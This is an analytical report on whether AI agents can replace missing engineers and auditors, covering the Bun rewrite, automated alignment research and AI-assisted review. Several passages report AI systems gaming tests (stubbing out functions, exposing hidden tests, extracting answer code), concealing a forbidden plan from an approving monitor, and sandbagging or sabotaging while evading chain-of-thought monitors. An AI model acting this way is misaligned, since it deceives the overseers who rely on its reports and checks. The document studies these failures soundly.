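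Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours in total. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors and give them access. Two auditors could therefore cover one company with a single sample. To get the same 99% assurance for each of ten departments separately, the company would need 170 audits a quarter. If each pair of auditors completed two audits a week, that would take about 14 auditors, more than METR and Apollo together have placed at Anthropic and OpenAI under the agreements that give team sizes.

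#### Objections

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the proposal at an AI company and that their grading criteria are immature. Their trial would measure whether two auditors give the same grades, but agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. They also admit that if the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit could have missed gaps.

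As a check, auditors could also examine some engineers on contributions they had never worked on, without being told which engineers these were. If many of these engineers passed after a day's reading, the audit would be measuring general skill or fluency instead of knowledge of the system.

Polanyi's work suggests a deeper problem with oral examinations, which test only what people can put into words. An engineer who can find almost any fault might explain herself badly, while a fluent colleague who has read the design documents might pass and then not know what to do in an incident. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for nerves and limited English, which addresses only part of the problem. Auditors could add a practical test in which the team diagnoses a planted fault.

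Independence is a more familiar problem, because an auditor who halts a release costs the company money and may not be invited back. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company does not choose. The current voluntary agreements fall far short of this. Even METR's access at Anthropic would not be enough for a full comprehension audit, because it excludes the models' architecture, one of the things contributors must understand deeply.

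People who expect AI to take over auditing object that, if AI reviewers find more faults than people do, halting a good release because its makers cannot explain it could delay useful improvements, including safety fixes. Bodkin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who would rely on AI review, which is reasonable for systems that could do serious harm. That burden is harder to justify for the insurer's assistant, whose wrong answers are usually easy to correct, and for which two expert auditors might cost more than the faults they prevent.

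## Tests of AI tools as substitutes for missing practitioners

If AI can explain, test and fix code that nobody remembers, a company may be able to manage with a smaller staff. This is the best reply to the claim that losing practitioners makes deployed AI systems harder to understand, audit and repair. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects engineers to spend less time writing code and more time specifying systems, designing them and verifying the results. Tests from 2026 support the reply well for tasks where a program can check the result, but much less for tasks where a person has to judge it.

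### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig programmers have to avoid by hand. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating the original 535,496 lines, not counting comments, took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

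Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and tried the resulting guide on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies did not see the translator's reasoning, so it could not influence their reviews. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then every failing test.

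Bun's tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the new version only when it passed every test, without skipping or deleting any. By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic uses the translated program in its own product.

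Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But anyone can run the result, and it is strong evidence that AI can translate a large program quickly.

The Bun rewrite is much weaker evidence that AI can replace missing practitioners, because Bun's most important practitioner, Sumner, was there throughout. He had written the first version by hand. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. He also read much of the old and new code side by side.

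One regression got past all the reviewers and tests. The old program could track about 8.4 million long file names. An agent gave one setting a temporary value that nobody replaced, which cut the limit to about 270,000, and some users' projects reached the new limit. Someone who knew why the original number was so large might have noticed the mistake, but it got through even though Sumner knew Bun better than anyone.

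### Code that nobody remembers

A state with an old benefits program in COBOL may have neither the program's author nor a thorough set of tests. An AI agent could create tests by running the program on past claims and recording the outputs. If a translation gives the same outputs, it preserves what the old program did on those claims, even where nobody can explain why the program did it.

A translation would preserve the old program's errors too. The agents that translated Bun copied an off-by-one index error from the original. Recorded answers also cannot show whether the program ever paid people what the law required, or what it should do after the law changes. Claims filed before Congress added new benefits in 2020, for example, could not have contained the right answers for those benefits.

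AI agents are similarly limited when explaining old code. An agent can read the insurer's document feed and report that it drops every policy with a certain code. If the reason was a phone call from the sales department seven years ago, the agent won't find it in the feed and may suggest a plausible but wrong one. The insurer can often find out by asking the sales department, so the reply is partly right in such cases. The insurer needs someone who knows insurance more than machine learning, and perhaps doesn't need the engineer who built the feed.

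### Agents that reduce known alignment failures

Repairing a model's behaviour, unlike repairing code, usually means training the model again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could do this without step-by-step direction for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, made-up claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

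For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's work. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions.

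Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the distance to a perfect result it covered on each test:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

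The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also helped on a test that no agent had worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in repeated runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The researchers then implemented the ideas and scored them as they had scored the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

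The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring increased this advantage, because an idea that failed on one test got zero and the researcher could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

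Agents appear able to try many more ideas for similar money. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, while a researcher cost up to $1,200 for one idea. The agents did equally well whether they chose their own starting point or started from a researcher's idea, so the researchers' experience seems to have added little for this kind of work.

People still did essential work in deciding what counted as a failure and building tests for it. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve only one test score, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so someone had to know that one test was not enough.

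#### Audits by AI

Chen and colleagues checked the agents' methods with Petri, a tool that automatically audits a model by putting it in difficult situations over several turns of conversation. The methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. This is useful evidence for automated auditing because, in that part of the study, nobody had used Petri's results to choose the methods.

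In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, the result is weaker evidence that the model had become safer in general than it would otherwise be.

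The human auditors in Marks and colleagues' trial had a harder job than Petri, because they had to discover an objective nobody had described to them. Petri searched for ten failures that people had already named.

### Good engineering, poor research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no score to improve. They took the main questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

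The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. In one small example of AI diagnosing an operational fault, an agent traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing system directory and repaired it. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made predictions about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

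The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they did not work, concluded that no such signal could.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, but it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones. The agents couldn't tell which criticisms mattered, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

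This would be a serious weakness in an engineer investigating a fault. Suppose the insurer's agent suspects the document feed, checks 20 documents, finds nothing wrong and rules the feed out. If the bad dates affect one document in 200, there is about a 90% chance that none of those 20 has one. An engineer who knew that the feed mixes several sources would probably check more documents before looking elsewhere.

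The study covers only two papers, and the graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the agents' versions. However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Most maintenance requires less originality than a conference paper, so agents that fail at research could still maintain a data pipeline well.

This study and Chen and colleagues' study both mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. The model did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The studies differed in other ways, including how many attempts the agents had, but this difference matters most for a company deciding what to delegate.

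### When a model cheats on the test

A company that wants to replace engineers with AI needs to know how capable the AI is, which has become harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, it put code in its intermediate answers to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

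The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, the time horizon is about 11 hours. If it leaves them out, the time horizon is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

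A model that cheats on an evaluation might not cheat when repairing a system, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. But in ordinary maintenance, an agent that has to make a failing test pass can take a similar shortcut by writing code that satisfies only that test instead of fixing the fault. An engineer who looks only at the test result will not notice.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to copy the format of a test, or to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that had to approve it. None of this affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. Their monitor read the agents' written reasoning, and it worked partly because some agents openly described what they were doing.

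### Reasoning that reveals less

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. If an agent changes the insurer's document feed, reading this record can partly replace asking the author why. In 2025, a group that included several OpenAI researchers called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

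OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors.

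OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests where OpenAI asked for it. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text.

Astra's lower number of flags may well reflect real improvement, but the count cannot show this if the model has also become better at avoiding flags. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

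The reasoning of future models may be even harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Companies could still prevent this by agreeing on a standard, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has urged.

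An unreliable explanation from an agent matters less for ordinary repairs, because an engineer can test whether a change works without trusting it. She needs the explanation more when she wants to know which options the agent rejected, or whether it detected a danger and continued anyway.

### Checking the checker

Many companies will use AI to review changes and keep a person to check the AI. Suppose a batch of changes contains 1,000 faults and the AI reviewer misses 100 of them. An engineer who catches half of those leaves 50 in the system. If her skill has faded and she catches only a fifth, she leaves 80, or 60% more.

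People who expect AI to take over the checking can use the same numbers to show that better tools can more than make up for lost skill. Without the AI, the skilled engineer would leave 500 faults, far more than the less skilled engineer leaves with it. If a newer AI reviewer misses only 50 faults, the less skilled engineer leaves 40, fewer than the skilled engineer left with the older reviewer.

This arithmetic assumes that the engineer is as good at finding the faults the AI misses as she is at finding faults in general. The number left is

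$$R = M(1-c)$$

where $M$ is the number of faults the AI misses and $c$ is the share of *those* faults that the engineer catches. In every row of the following table, the skilled engineer would catch half of all 1,000 faults if she worked alone, and the less skilled one a fifth.

| Faults the AI misses | Left by the skilled engineer | Left by the less skilled engineer | Extra faults from lost skill |
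|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually easy for people (they catch 90% or 36%) | 10 | 64 | 54 |
| No easier or harder than others (50% or 20%) | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Hard for people too (10% or 4%) | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Invisible to people too (0%) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Losing skill does the most harm when people can catch faults that the AI misses. When people and the AI miss the same faults, losing skill matters little because even a skilled engineer adds little protection. A company in that position could find that its experienced and inexperienced reviewers let through equally many faults and wrongly conclude that its systems were safe without experts.

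*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect people to miss many of AI's errors. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the subject of the test to the model being tested.

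A second AI reviewer could take the engineer's place, but how much it helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If it also misses a tenth of all faults, independently of the first, only 10 of the original 1,000 remain. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that models with the same weights, training process or data tend to make related errors. In the extreme case, a second copy of the same model misses the same 100 faults. In the Bun project, Claude did both the translating and the reviewing. Most of the regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, which any reviewer comparing the two could easily miss. Using another developer's model as the reviewer might help, though companies train their models on much of the same material.

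AI review also makes the engineer's job more monotonous. If the 1,000 faults are spread over 20,000 changes, with at most one in each, one change in 20 is faulty. After the AI has caught 900 of the faults, only about one in 190 of the changes it approves is faulty. Bainbridge's point that people are bad at watching for rare events applies even to an engineer who has lost no skill. A 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues found that people verify more and defer less to automation when they feel accountable for the decision, so making a named engineer responsible may help.

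An employer can measure $c$ directly by planting faults in a copy of its system, collecting the ones its AI reviewer misses, and asking engineers to find them without help. Testing engineers on faults in general would not measure $c$.

### What a program can check and what takes judgement

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such standards. Fuzzy tasks are especially dangerous where human judgement is unreliable. Most jobs at the insurer include both kinds.

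| Task | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the document feed into another language | Whether both versions give the same output | Whether the old output was right |
| Stop a crash | Whether the crash still happens | Whether the fix hides a deeper fault |
| Make the serving software faster | Speed, and whether the answers match | How much difference in the answers is acceptable |
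| Reduce a known bad habit in the model | Scores on tests kept out of training | Whether the tests resemble customers' questions |
| Find out why the assistant cites expired policies | Whether the errors stop when someone removes the suspected cause | Which causes to consider, and when to stop looking |
| Add policies that customers can suspend | Whether the code follows the rule | What the rule should be |
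| Release an update | Whether it passed every required test | Whether those tests are enough |

Most of the evidence for AI as a substitute comes from tasks like those in the middle column. Bun had tests, and Chen and colleagues' agents had scores. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to make decisions like those in the last column, and made them badly.

Mistakes of judgement are also easier to correct in some systems than in others. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about research meant to show that a very capable model is safe, because a company cannot learn by releasing a dangerous one and seeing what happens. The insurer can release an update to a few customers, watch for complaints and restore the old version. It can therefore let an agent make some judgements that would be reckless to delegate at a frontier AI company.

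People can also move work from the last column to the middle one by writing a test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the update that made GPT-4o flattering, so agents that improve test scores would have had nothing to work on. Now that such tests exist, agents can reduce sycophancy within days. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would build a test automatically from a few examples of a new failure. Someone still has to notice the first examples, and experienced testers like OpenAI's remain useful for that.
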